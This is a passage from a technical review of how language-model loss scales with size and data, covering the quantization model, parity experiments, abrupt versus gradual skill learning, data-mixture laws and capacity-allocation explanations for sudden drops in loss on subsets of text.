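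A follow-up experiment used tasks that needed two parities. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1, so guessing without knowing either parity gives a loss of about 0.56 nats. Each of the 32 tasks had one parity of its own and one shared by all of them. On one task examined closely, the loss first dropped to about 0.35 nats, when the network had learned the task's own parity, and stayed there until the network learned the shared one. We would expect a loss of 0.35 from knowing one parity, because half the time that parity determines the answer and half the time the network still has to guess. Subsets of the data that need several quanta can therefore improve in a few visible stages.

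Dependencies between tasks also affected the order in which networks learned them. In some pairs, the answer to one task (the parent) was an input to the other (the child). Networks learned the parent first when the child was only 1.1 times as frequent, but when the child was five times as frequent, they learned most of the children first, apparently without relying on the parent's answer. Minniti and colleagues conclude that the order depends on both how often a skill is useful and how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned.

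### Sharp transitions during training

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills abruptly and does not derive this from the way they train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* supplies a simple mechanism. In its model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. When either one grows, the other grows faster, so progress is slow at first and then accelerates until the skill is nearly complete. The strength of skill k, as a fraction of its final value, follows the S-shaped curve

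1 / (1 + c·e^(−r·p_k·t)),

where t is training time, r is a constant and c is large if the skill starts out weak. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, it goes from 10% to 90% within about one doubling of training time. If it starts at a millionth, the same rise takes only 38% more training. The frequency p_k changes when the rise happens but not its shape on a logarithmic time axis.

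The researchers fitted one constant in their model to a neural network that learned a single parity task, and could then predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five tasks. However, their model starts with every skill already available and only increases each skill's strength, while a neural network also has to learn which bits matter.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a result that includes this discovery. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. The network had to reproduce a function with P components,

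f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x).

Here x is an input with d coordinates, each v is a hidden direction, each a is the strength of a component, and σ is a fixed function. The network knows σ but has to find the directions and strengths. The proof requires the following conditions:

- The inputs are random, with independent, normally distributed coordinates.
- The hidden directions are perpendicular to one another, and their number is small compared with d.
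- The function σ is symmetric around zero, and its lowest-order term has degree of at least 4 when written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials for normally distributed inputs.
- The network has two layers and somewhat more neurons than the number of directions it is to learn.
- Its weights start extremely small, it trains both layers together with very small steps, and it sees a fresh example at each step.
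- The loss is the squared error, not the cross-entropy that language models use.

Under these conditions, each component the network learns has its own critical time T. The network makes almost no progress on that component until shortly before T, and shortly after T it has recovered the component's direction and strength almost exactly.

The simplest case shows why the change is so sharp. Let u be the squared overlap between a neuron's direction and a hidden direction, where 0 means that they are perpendicular and 1 that they coincide. A random start gives a value of about 1/d. While u is small, it grows at a rate proportional to u², and so

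u(t) = u(0) / (1 − t/T).

If u starts at 0.001, it is only 0.002 at half the critical time and 0.01 at 90% of it. At 99% it is 0.1, and the neuron then quickly lines up with the hidden direction. Nearly all the training time goes into a search that barely changes the loss. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) mentions earlier evidence of the same kind of hidden progress. A network can therefore be changing internally before its loss suddenly drops.

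Ren and colleagues next let the strengths follow a power law, with a_p proportional to p^(−β) and β above 1/2. The network learns component p at a time proportional to p^β, which reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p^(−2β). The total loss from the unlearned components therefore falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. With m neurons it can learn roughly m components, which leaves a loss proportional to m^(−(2β−1)).

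Setting α = 2β − 1 makes these exponents comparable with those of the quantization model, because the components then contribute to the loss in the same proportions as the quanta. The exponent for the number of neurons is then α, as in the formula for parameters. The exponent for training time is 2α/(α+1), twice the value that Michaud and colleagues derived, because the time to learn a component grows only as the square root of its rarity. This difference disappears when the training step size is suited to the number of examples available, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1) for examples.

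In this network, one neuron can be drawn towards several directions, and neurons affect one another through the shared error. Ren and colleagues proved that these interactions stay small enough for the components to behave almost independently, rather than assuming separate skills from the start as some models do. In a simulation with 1,024 components and 2,048 input coordinates, the total loss roughly followed a power law, with a slightly steeper slope than predicted.

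However, the result depends heavily on the condition on σ. Ren and colleagues chose functions for which SGD has a long plateau, and they used that property to keep the components separate. Their result does not cover functions with a lowest-order term of degree 2, and it does not show whether natural text contains components of this kind.

### Was the discreteness built in?

An obvious objection to the parity experiment is that Michaud and colleagues built most of their findings into its design. They divided the data into separate tasks, gave the tasks power-law frequencies and chose a problem in which knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. It would therefore have been surprising if the loss on a task had declined in many small stages.

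Networks of limited width solved some tasks, mostly the frequent ones, and stayed at chance on others. This part of the result was not built into the experiment. The networks could have learned the tasks in a different order, or a small network could have spread its neurons over all 500 tasks and solved none of them well. The experiment shows that abrupt gains on parts of the data can add up to a smooth overall loss in a trained network. Whether this happens in language models depends on whether text has a similar structure.

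Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation for the gradual improvement that seems typical of language models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up, although many skills build on others. The paired tasks of Minniti and colleagues show that such dependence can change the order of learning even among parities.

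The evidence for power-law frequencies in real text is also weak. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose losses would respond similarly to the same parameter changes. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

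If the quantization model is right, the way the Pythia models' loss depends on model size implies that the sizes of these groups should fall off with rank at an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. When the researchers applied the same method to their parity data, where the true exponent was known to be 1.4, it gave about 1.1. With an error that large, the method can't distinguish 1.08 from a range of other values.

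### The alternative: gradual learning in parallel

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, keeps the idea of separate units with power-law frequencies, but in this theory networks learn them gradually and many at a time. All possible inputs are points on a grid with many dimensions, and two neighbouring points are connected if the same rule handles both. Brill assumes that the connections are random. At a critical density, they form clusters whose sizes follow a power law, with a few huge clusters and many small ones. Each cluster corresponds to a quantum. The power law therefore follows from the theory, which also fixes α at 1 for data with six or more dimensions.

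Within a cluster, the right answer changes continuously from point to point, so even a rough approximation is useful. If a model devotes n units of capacity to a cluster, the loss on that cluster falls as n^−s, where s depends on the type of model and the shape of the cluster. Brill works out how to divide a model's limited capacity among clusters to minimize overall loss. When capacity is small, all of it should go to the largest cluster. As the fit there improves, adding capacity helps less, and eventually some should go to the next cluster. A larger model therefore covers more clusters and also fits the earlier ones better.

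For networks built from the common ReLU neuron, Brill estimates that s is 1. Once a cluster has begun to receive capacity, its loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to model size, apart from a logarithmic correction. Halving the loss takes about a doubling of model size, and removing 90% of it takes a little more than a tenfold increase. With s = 0.5, the same reductions take fourfold and hundredfold increases. The loss on the cluster is flat up to some model size and then starts to fall, without an abrupt drop. Brill notes that even a prediction that depends on a single quantum might show no noticeable jump.

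The evidence for this alternative is also limited. Brill tested it on simulated clusters with a method that predicts each value from the nearest known example, and did not train neural networks. The overall loss matched the theory well, and loss on individual clusters plateaued and then declined gradually. But gradual learning was built into these simulations because the values within each cluster varied continuously, just as discreteness was built into the parity tasks. The results do not contradict each other, since Brill's theory excludes algorithmic datasets such as multitask sparse parity.

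When clusters are easy enough to fit, Brill's theory gives the same exponents as the quantization model, α for model size and α/(α+1) for data, so a power law in the overall loss can't show which account is right. The loss on a single unit drops within a narrow range of sizes in the quantization model, but declines over a tenfold range or more in Brill's. This difference is hard to measure in real text, because a gradual decline could also come from several quanta that a model learns at different sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the many tokens on which Pythia's loss improved at more than one size in this way.

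## Single tokens, question groups and whole domains in models of different sizes

In the parity experiments, the researchers knew which examples needed which skill. Real text isn't labeled by skill, so researchers looking for jumps must choose how to divide it, and the result depends on how fine the division is. The loss on a single token sometimes drops abruptly from one model size to the next, while the loss on a broad domain such as code or web text usually declines smoothly. Many subsets of practical interest, such as a group of related facts or a particular task, lie in between.

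### Loss on single tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues divided the data as finely as possible, into single tokens. They used seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode tokens. The researchers recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million test tokens from the Pile.

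For the first six models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which means that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5.6%. Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar exponent, 0.076. Michaud and colleagues left out the largest model when they measured the exponent because it did not fit the trend.

The curves for individual tokens varied widely. On some tokens the loss stayed high up to a certain model size and then dropped. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after genetic traits that depend on a single gene, because in the quantization model a single quantum would account for the drop. On most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic, because several quanta would each lower the loss a little. Both names fit only if models learn in discrete pieces and a larger model adds new pieces to those of a smaller one.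 They acknowledge that a larger model might instead learn different things.

Text also differs from parity in how the losses are distributed. Pythia's losses on individual tokens did not form two clusters. They would if text worked like the parity tasks, which a network has either solved or not, and tokens would then move from one cluster to the other as models grew. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but those tokens contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

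This result rules out the simplest version of the quantization model, in which every token has the same loss before a jump and the same loss after it. Skills could still be discrete, because some tokens are inherently harder to predict than others. After "the capital of France is", one continuation is nearly certain, but after "yesterday she met", thousands are plausible. The losses before and after a jump would therefore differ from token to token and could fill the space between the two clusters.

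Each model size had only one training run, so some of the clean jumps could be due to chance. Suppose that success on 1% of the 10 million tokens is a coin toss at each of the seven sizes. Of the 128 possible sequences of successes and failures, six consist of failures at the smaller sizes followed by successes at all the larger ones, so about 4,700 tokens would show a clean jump by chance. Michaud and colleagues raised this problem and suggested training several models with different seeds at each size to see whether their average loss on such a token declines gradually.

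### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

The average over a larger group of examples is less sensitive to chance, but it can hide opposing trends within the group. Wu and Lo looked for such trends in benchmark questions by testing 56 public models from 19 families and plotting the results against training compute.

To measure small changes, they used a variant of the Brier score,

score = −(1 − p)²,

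where p is the probability of the right option, rescaled to the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this one ignores the split among the wrong options.

For each benchmark, Wu and Lo chose by eye the amount of compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply. This was about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU and 6 × 10²² for a set of arithmetic questions. They defined a question's difficulty by the average score of the models below that threshold, then sorted the questions into ten equal groups.

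On the hardest questions, the score followed a U shape as compute increased, getting worse and then improving. On the easiest questions, it followed an inverted U and then rose steadily. The two trends roughly offset each other until the score on the easy questions began its final rise, at about the threshold. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six benchmarks.

One of the easy MMLU questions asks which of four foods is made from cacao seeds. Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters assigned probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32% to "chocolate". A hard question asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. The same models assigned probabilities of 17%, 4% and 8% to the right answer, 7.

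For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a simpler task that leads them to the wrong answer. One question asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". On average, the smaller models gave it 18%, while they gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But ignoring the negation doesn't explain why they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows.

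The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may have created part of the pattern. Models below the threshold are close to chance on MMLU, so a question may count as easy only because many small models share a habit, such as preferring a certain letter, that happens to favour the right option. If larger models lose the habit, scores on these questions fall towards chance, while scores on the "hard" questions rise towards it. The published examples show some sign of such habits. On four of six hard questions, about unrelated subjects, the smallest Pythia model gave one option 48% and each of the others 17%. The cancellation is also unsurprising, because if the total is flat, any changes in the groups have to offset one another.

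The same sorting procedure produced no opposing trends on three benchmarks without a sudden gain, and most groups there improved steadily. This is evidence that sorting doesn't fully explain the opposing trends. A stronger test would sort the questions using one set of small models and plot the scores of another.

The pattern also depends on rescaling the probabilities to the listed options. When Wu and Lo used the unrescaled probability of the right option, no group of arithmetic questions got worse with compute, and the overall score no longer rose sharply. The same was true of Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian. The U shapes on these two benchmarks therefore come from competition between the listed options, and the probability of the right answer itself shows no sign of a jump. On MMLU, however, the overall score stayed flat and then rose sharply even without rescaling.

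### Forecasting the rise from smaller models

Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to predict when accuracy would rise. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold and works as follows:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty, and set the middle group aside.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores and one of degree 2 to the hard group's, both as functions of the logarithm of compute.
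3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy, using the nearly straight-line relation between score and accuracy among the small models.

They compared Slice-and-Sandwich's forecasts with those from an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On a benchmark of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted too large a rise, while the S-shaped curve predicted none.

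These are forecasts of known results, and the method had two advantages a real forecaster would lack. Wu and Lo located each threshold by looking at the full accuracy curve, so they knew the rise began just after the last model in the fit. They also chose the polynomial degrees to match the shapes they expected. A parabola fitted to the bottom of a U must keep rising, so part of the predicted improvement comes from the choice of formula. The method still shows that results from small models can contain information about a later rise even when their average scores are flat, at least on multiple-choice questions. For tasks that require an exact written answer, the method would need a suitable continuous metric.

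### Predicting the loss on one dataset from another

Evidence from broader subsets mostly points the other way. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. One dataset consisted entirely of code, and others had little or none. To relate a model's loss on its own kind of text to its loss on another kind, they fitted a shifted power law,

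L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

Here L₀ is the loss on the kind of text the model trained on and L₁ is the loss on the other kind. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values these losses would reach with unlimited parameters and data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The same form relates the losses of two models that trained on different datasets but have the same size and number of training tokens. For such pairs, κ was between 0.88 and 1.13. So if the gap between one model's loss and its lowest possible value halves, the other model's gap shrinks by 46% to 54%. The curves also gave good predictions for six models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest models used in the fit.

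A curve of this form has no plateau followed by a drop. If the loss on code stayed flat while the loss on web text kept falling, and the loss on code then dropped suddenly, the measurements would not fit the curve.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the right answer in multiple-choice benchmarks and often found κ below 1. This means that the same reduction in training loss lowers the benchmark loss more when the training loss is closer to its floor. With κ = 0.5 and K = 1, for example, reducing the training loss from 1.0 to 0.9 nats above its floor lowers the benchmark loss by 0.05 nats, but a reduction from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the benchmark loss by 0.13. The researchers suggest that these tasks may belong to a rare part of the training text that models fit only when they are larger or further into training, which is close to the idea that small models neglect rare subsets.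 But the improvement sped up gradually, and they concluded that it showed no emergent behaviour.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the same formula fitted more than 6,000 saved copies of models with several designs, including Mamba, which differs substantially from the transformer. One set of Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, the science benchmark, yet their loss on the right answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tests. For some datasets, the fit was worse when the loss was high, usually early in training.

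Changing the training data shifted the curves a great deal, while changing the size of the model had little or no effect. In these experiments, when a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly had the same training loss, their losses on other datasets were also about the same. At this level of detail, there is no sign that small models predict some kinds of text less well than larger models with the same training loss.

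### Data-mixture laws

Developers also want to know how the loss on each domain depends on the composition of the training data. Let rᵢ be the mixing ratio of domain i, the fraction of training tokens that come from it. According to a survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), one of the earliest formulas makes the loss on a domain an exponential function of these ratios,

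L = c + a·exp(t₁r₁ + … + tₖrₖ),

for a fixed model size and number of training steps. The survey says that treating the mixture separately from model size and the amount of data introduces a non-negligible error.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, included all three in one formula. With N parameters and D training tokens, their additive law is

L = E + 1/(C₁r₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖrₖ^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

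where the other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain whose loss the law predicts. In this law, extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount whatever the mixture. Their joint law allows A and B to depend on the mixing ratios, so that the benefit of a larger model can depend on its training data.

The researchers fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven domains, and tested the laws on models with 3 and 7 billion. The following table gives the average errors on the larger models. For the additive law, the last column adds a calculation of the share of a domain's data whose loss would have to fall by 5 nats to change the domain's overall loss by as much as the error, assuming a domain loss of 2 nats.

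| Domain | Error of additive law | Error of joint law | Share of the domain needed to match the additive law's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.31% | 0.34% | 0.12% |
| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| Common Crawl (web text) | 0.58% | 0.90% | 0.23% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
| GitHub (code) | 1.17% | 2.51% | 0.47% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.09% | 1.62% | 0.84% |
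| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% | 1.8% |

These errors make a large jump across a whole domain unlikely between the sizes tested. Even Wikipedia's 4.45% error is about 0.09 nats if its loss is 2 nats.

Other domain laws also predict larger models well, though these are often not much larger than the models used to fit the laws. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) used models below 2.7 billion parameters to fit a law for the loss on single clusters of data. Its predictions for models with 2.7 billion parameters had an R² close to 1. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolated from 200 million to 700 million parameters on four domains. For German text, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) used models with up to 340 million parameters to predict one with 539 million. None of these three tests included models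 large enough to show a threshold at 5 billion parameters.

### Where domain laws fail

Some extrapolations go wrong. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a limited amount of training data to fit power laws to the losses on StackExchange and on Hacker News, a discussion site. With ten times as much data, the observed losses diverged significantly from the predictions, and the order of the domains by importance reversed.

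An extrapolation can fail because of a sudden change, but also because a smooth curve was fitted with the wrong formula or with too little data. Shukor and colleagues predicted StackExchange losses to within 0.4% on average, which suggests that the failure came more from the set-up than from that kind of text. Yuan and colleagues reported the failure as a reason to prefer their own method, which chooses the mixture during training without such a law.

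A law can also fail because it leaves out the training mixture. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. A standard law with only parameters and total tokens fitted two programming benchmarks poorly, with an R² of 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.20 on MBPP. The researchers then multiplied the law's data term, B/D^β, by a factor

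(rₖD)^(−γₖrₖ)

for each training domain k. A positive γₖ means that text from that domain speeds up improvement on the benchmark. The R² rose to 0.92 and 0.88. In one set of models, removing code from the training data reduced β on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18.

Public models of different sizes often also differ in their training data. If a larger model trained on much more code, its better programming score could look like a size threshold. Real thresholds are still possible despite the good fit of the improved law, because Hamidieh and colleagues converted the benchmark scores to ranks before fitting. Ranks preserve the order of the models but not the distances between their scores, so a large jump in score can look the same as a small one.

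### Narrower subsets inside a smooth domain

A domain's loss curve, like the overall loss curve, can be smooth even if the loss drops suddenly on a small subset of its tokens. Even in C4, the domain whose loss is predicted most accurately, the prediction error could hide such a drop on 0.1% of the tokens, or 10 million tokens in a domain of 10 billion.

The experiments also did not test the conditions under which a model might fail to learn a domain. Shukor and colleagues set a minimum mixing ratio of 0.1 for every domain in the mixtures they used for fitting. At that ratio, a domain contributes a substantial part of the training loss, so training pushes a model of any size to learn it. A set of facts that makes up one token in 100,000 contributes far less to the loss, so the pressure to learn it is much weaker.

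The loss on a domain can be smooth even when a model lacks the capacity for everything. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) treats training as dividing limited capacity among domains, in a way that depends on the data mixture and the size of the model. It assumes that the loss on each domain follows a power law, so these losses can be smooth even though the domains compete for capacity. Whether such competition can also produce a sudden drop depends on how the loss on a subset of the data changes when that subset receives its first units of capacity.

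## Why limited capacity can make a subset's loss fall suddenly

When a model can't store everything in its training data, its overall loss is lowest if it stores whatever lowers that loss most per unit of capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this with the knapsack problem of filling a limited bag with the items that are most valuable for the space they take up. A small model may learn nothing about a subset, even one it has room for, because storing other text lowers the overall loss more for the same capacity. As the model grows, it stores the most useful parts of the other text, and at some point the neglected subset becomes the best use of additional capacity.

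### The best learner with a given capacity

Gu and colleagues define capacity as the amount of information a model can store, measured in bits. They imagine that the world could have turned out in many ways. For example, a certain person might have been born in 1996 or in 1999. A model stores information about the world to the extent that a different world would have produced a different model. The standard measure of this is mutual information, written I. If a model gives the same answers in every possible world, I is 0. If it has memorized which of 200 equally likely cities a person was born in, it has stored log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A model with N parameters of b bits each can hold at most bN bits.

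They then define

F(M) = the lowest expected loss that any learning algorithm can reach with I ≤ M,

where the expected loss is an average over the possible worlds. An algorithm that reaches F(M) is an optimal learner with capacity M. The downward slope of F at M is the marginal value, the fall in loss from one more unit of capacity.

### Equally frequent facts on their own

Suppose the training text contains a number of random facts, and each one decides the next token in a share p of all predictions. Let H be the total uncertainty about these facts before training, in bits. For 1,000 people's birth cities, H is about 7,640. The theorem for this case is

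F(M) = C + p × max(H − M, 0),

where C is the loss that would remain with unlimited capacity. Storing one bit about a fact saves one bit of loss whenever that fact comes up, which happens in a share p of predictions. Since every fact is equally frequent, every bit has the same value, and the loss falls in a straight line until the model knows everything. There is no flat stretch and no jump.

Experiments on models trained only on facts roughly agree. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can hold grows linearly with its size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters also held for one with 308 million.

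### The same facts mixed with web text

Now suppose that the facts make up a fraction r of the training data (the mixing ratio) and the rest is web text. One more bit spent on the facts lowers the overall loss by r × p. One more bit spent on web text lowers it by (1 − r) times the marginal value of capacity for web text, which shrinks as the model learns more of that text. Let M₀ be the capacity at which the two are equal. Gu and colleagues prove that an optimal learner behaves as follows:

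- If M is at most M₀, the loss on the facts is the same as if the model had learned none of them.
- If M is at least M₀ + H, the model has learned all of them.

In between, all additional capacity goes to the facts.

To find M₀, they assume that the best possible loss on web text follows a power law, C + A × M^−α, where C is now the floor for web text and A and α are positive constants. The marginal value for web text is then αA × M^−(α+1). Setting the two values equal, and leaving out constants and the factor 1 − r, which is close to 1 when facts are rare, gives

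M_threshold ~ (1/(rp))^(1/(α+1)).

The product rp is f, the frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture. Solving for f gives the lowest frequency at which a model of capacity M learns a fact:

f_threshold ~ M^−(α+1).

With α = 0.3, for example, doubling a model's capacity lets it store facts that are 2.5 times rarer. Storing a fact that is half as frequent takes 1.7 times the capacity. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues implies the same exponent for the rarest quantum a network can hold.

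The threshold depends on how often each fact appears and how useful the competing text is, so M can be far larger than H while the model still learns none of the facts. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reaches a similar result from a different assumption, that the model has access to the true distribution of the data but can store only a limited number of bits. In its experiments on classes with power-law frequencies, even small models improved on the common classes, but the loss on rare classes began to fall only at larger capacities.

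### Facts that a model can learn one at a time

In a made-up example, web text contributes 100/√m to the overall loss when it receives m units of capacity. The facts contribute 0.1 at first, and each unit they receive removes 0.00005, so learning all of them takes 2,000 units. If the facts are 2% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.

The marginal value for web text is 50/m^1.5, which is 0.00005 when m is 10,000. Below that capacity, every unit is worth more on web text, so the model learns no facts. From 10,000 to 12,000, every new unit goes to the facts. After that, all new capacity goes to web text again.

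The overall loss falls from 1.1 to 1.0 over this stretch with no break in its slope, because each unit lowers it by 0.00005 just before, during and just after the stretch. The web loss stays constant, whereas without the facts in the data it would have fallen to 0.913 by 12,000 units.

How often each fact appears matters more than how many facts there are. If a developer discards half of these facts but keeps the mixing ratio the same, each remaining fact appears twice as often, and each unit of capacity used on the facts is worth 0.0001. An optimal learner then starts learning them at a capacity of about 6,300 and finishes at 7,300. A model with 8,000 units would therefore learn all the facts in the halved set, though it would learn none if given the full set.

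### A skill that comes whole or not at all

Replace the facts with one skill that also costs 2,000 units and also removes 0.1 from the overall loss, but is useless until it is complete. The model should acquire it once the loss of 2,000 units raises the web loss by less than 0.1:

100/√(M − 2,000) − 100/√M < 0.1.

This happens at about M = 11,040. The skill's contribution drops from 0.1 to 0 in a single step, and the web contribution rises from 0.952 to 1.052. The two changes cancel, so the overall loss doesn't jump, but it starts to fall about 35% faster per unit.

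| Capacity | Web, with separate facts | Facts | Overall | Web, with indivisible skill | Skill | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.118 | 0.100 | 1.218 | 1.118 | 0.100 | 1.218 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| 11,000 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 1.050 | 0.953 | 0.100 | 1.053 |
| 11,100 | 1.000 | 0.045 | 1.045 | 1.048 | 0 | 1.048 |
| 12,000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
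| 14,000 | 0.913 | 0 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0 | 0.913 |

This example seems to contradict a lemma in the paper by Gu and colleagues that marginal value never increases with capacity. Their proof allows the learner to choose randomly between two algorithms. At M = 11,000, a coin toss could decide between a 10,000-unit model without the skill and a 12,000-unit model with it. The learner would use 11,000 units on average, and its average loss would be 1.05, the same as with separate facts.

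A real network has a fixed size and can't use capacity from another training run. The lemma therefore describes an average over runs and does not rule out a single network acquiring an indivisible skill all at once.

### When the change is a jump and when it is a ramp

The loss on the separate facts falls continuously over a range of capacity equal to H. The fall looks more abrupt when H is smaller compared with the threshold. In the example, the full decline takes 20% more capacity, but a realistic one could take much less. A set of 100,000 facts of 8 bits each needs 800,000 bits, or 400,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. If the threshold is at 100 million parameters, the whole decline happens within a 0.4% increase in model size. Developers usually train models whose sizes are much further apart, so they would see a sudden drop. If the facts needed twice as much capacity as the threshold,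 the loss would decline steadily while the model tripled in size.

The same reasoning applies when the mixing ratio changes and the model stays the same size. At a capacity of 12,000, the model in the example goes from learning no facts to learning all of them when their frequency rises by about 31%.

A short ramp also requires that the facts be about equally frequent. When α is 0.3, if their frequencies span a factor of 100, their capacity thresholds span a factor of about 35, and the loss on the whole set declines gradually. Gu and colleagues accept that a varied source such as Wikipedia may show no clear transition for this reason, although each fact in it still has its own threshold. In a set of uniform records, every fact has nearly the same marginal value, which helps explain why a whole subset might improve at once while most domains don't.

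There is no threshold when the first units of capacity are always very valuable. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* models each domain's loss as a power law, so the marginal value of capacity becomes very large as a domain's capacity approaches zero. An optimal learner therefore gives every domain some capacity from the start.

As evidence that models divide capacity differently as they grow, the paper compares three model sizes trained on mathematics and factual knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the mathematics loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. These ratios should be similar if both domains have similar exponents and their capacity grows in proportion to model size. But with similar exponents, the paper's formula keeps each domain's share of capacity almost constant,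 so it doesn't explain the difference either. The exponents may differ, or the largest model may have begun to learn facts that the smaller ones hadn't.

### The loss on competing text

If a subset improves because the model has shifted capacity to it from other text, the loss on that other text should stall or rise as the model grows. A metric artifact would have no such effect. The effect may be tiny, however. If an indivisible skill caused the drop described earlier on 0.1% of the tokens, the loss on the remaining text would rise by only about 0.005 nats.

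Some measurements by Gu and colleagues bear on this prediction at a fixed model size. They trained models with 410 million parameters on educational web text, and for most of the models they mixed in invented biographies. The following table gives the results for five of these models.

| Biographies in the dataset | Mixing ratio | Biography questions answered correctly | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
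| None | 0 | 0% | 2.667 |
| 1.28 million | 0.2 | 0.4% | 2.668 |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 2.688 |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 39.8% | 2.687 |
| 320,000 | 0.2 | 23.5% | 2.686 |

The web loss was about 0.02 higher in the models that had learned many biographies than in the model that was trained on the largest set and learned none, as competition for capacity predicts. But the loss was just as high in the model trained on 800,000 biographies, which could answer almost nothing. That model may have stored partial information that exact-match scoring missed. Another model, trained on the largest set at a mixing ratio of 0.3, had a web loss of 2.722 and also learned almost nothing, so competition for capacity can't be the only influence on web loss. A higher mixing ratio also reduces the amount of web text the model sees.

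### Capacity as a share of a dimension

Bits are only one way to measure capacity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it for a single layer of a network, using the features of the input, such as the presence of a certain word. The layer represents each feature i by a vector Wᵢ in a space with D dimensions, one per neuron. The capacity of feature i is

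Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If Wᵢ is perpendicular to every other vector, Cᵢ is 1 and the feature has a whole dimension to itself. Three vectors of equal length spread evenly around a plane have a capacity of 2/3 each. A feature that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than D.

Minimizing the loss under this limit gives the same rule as before. At the optimum, all partly represented features have the same marginal value. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal value is below that level even at a capacity of 0, and a full dimension if its marginal value is above that level even at a capacity of 1. This holds for any capacity formula, as long as extra capacity never makes the loss worse and every division within the limits is possible.

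Whether a feature gets a capacity between 0 and 1 depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as the feature gains more. If each addition helps less than the last, two features can share a dimension, because moving capacity from one to the other eventually stops being worthwhile. If each addition helps more than the last, the best division gives a feature either a full dimension or none.

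Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a small network that has to compute

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … ,

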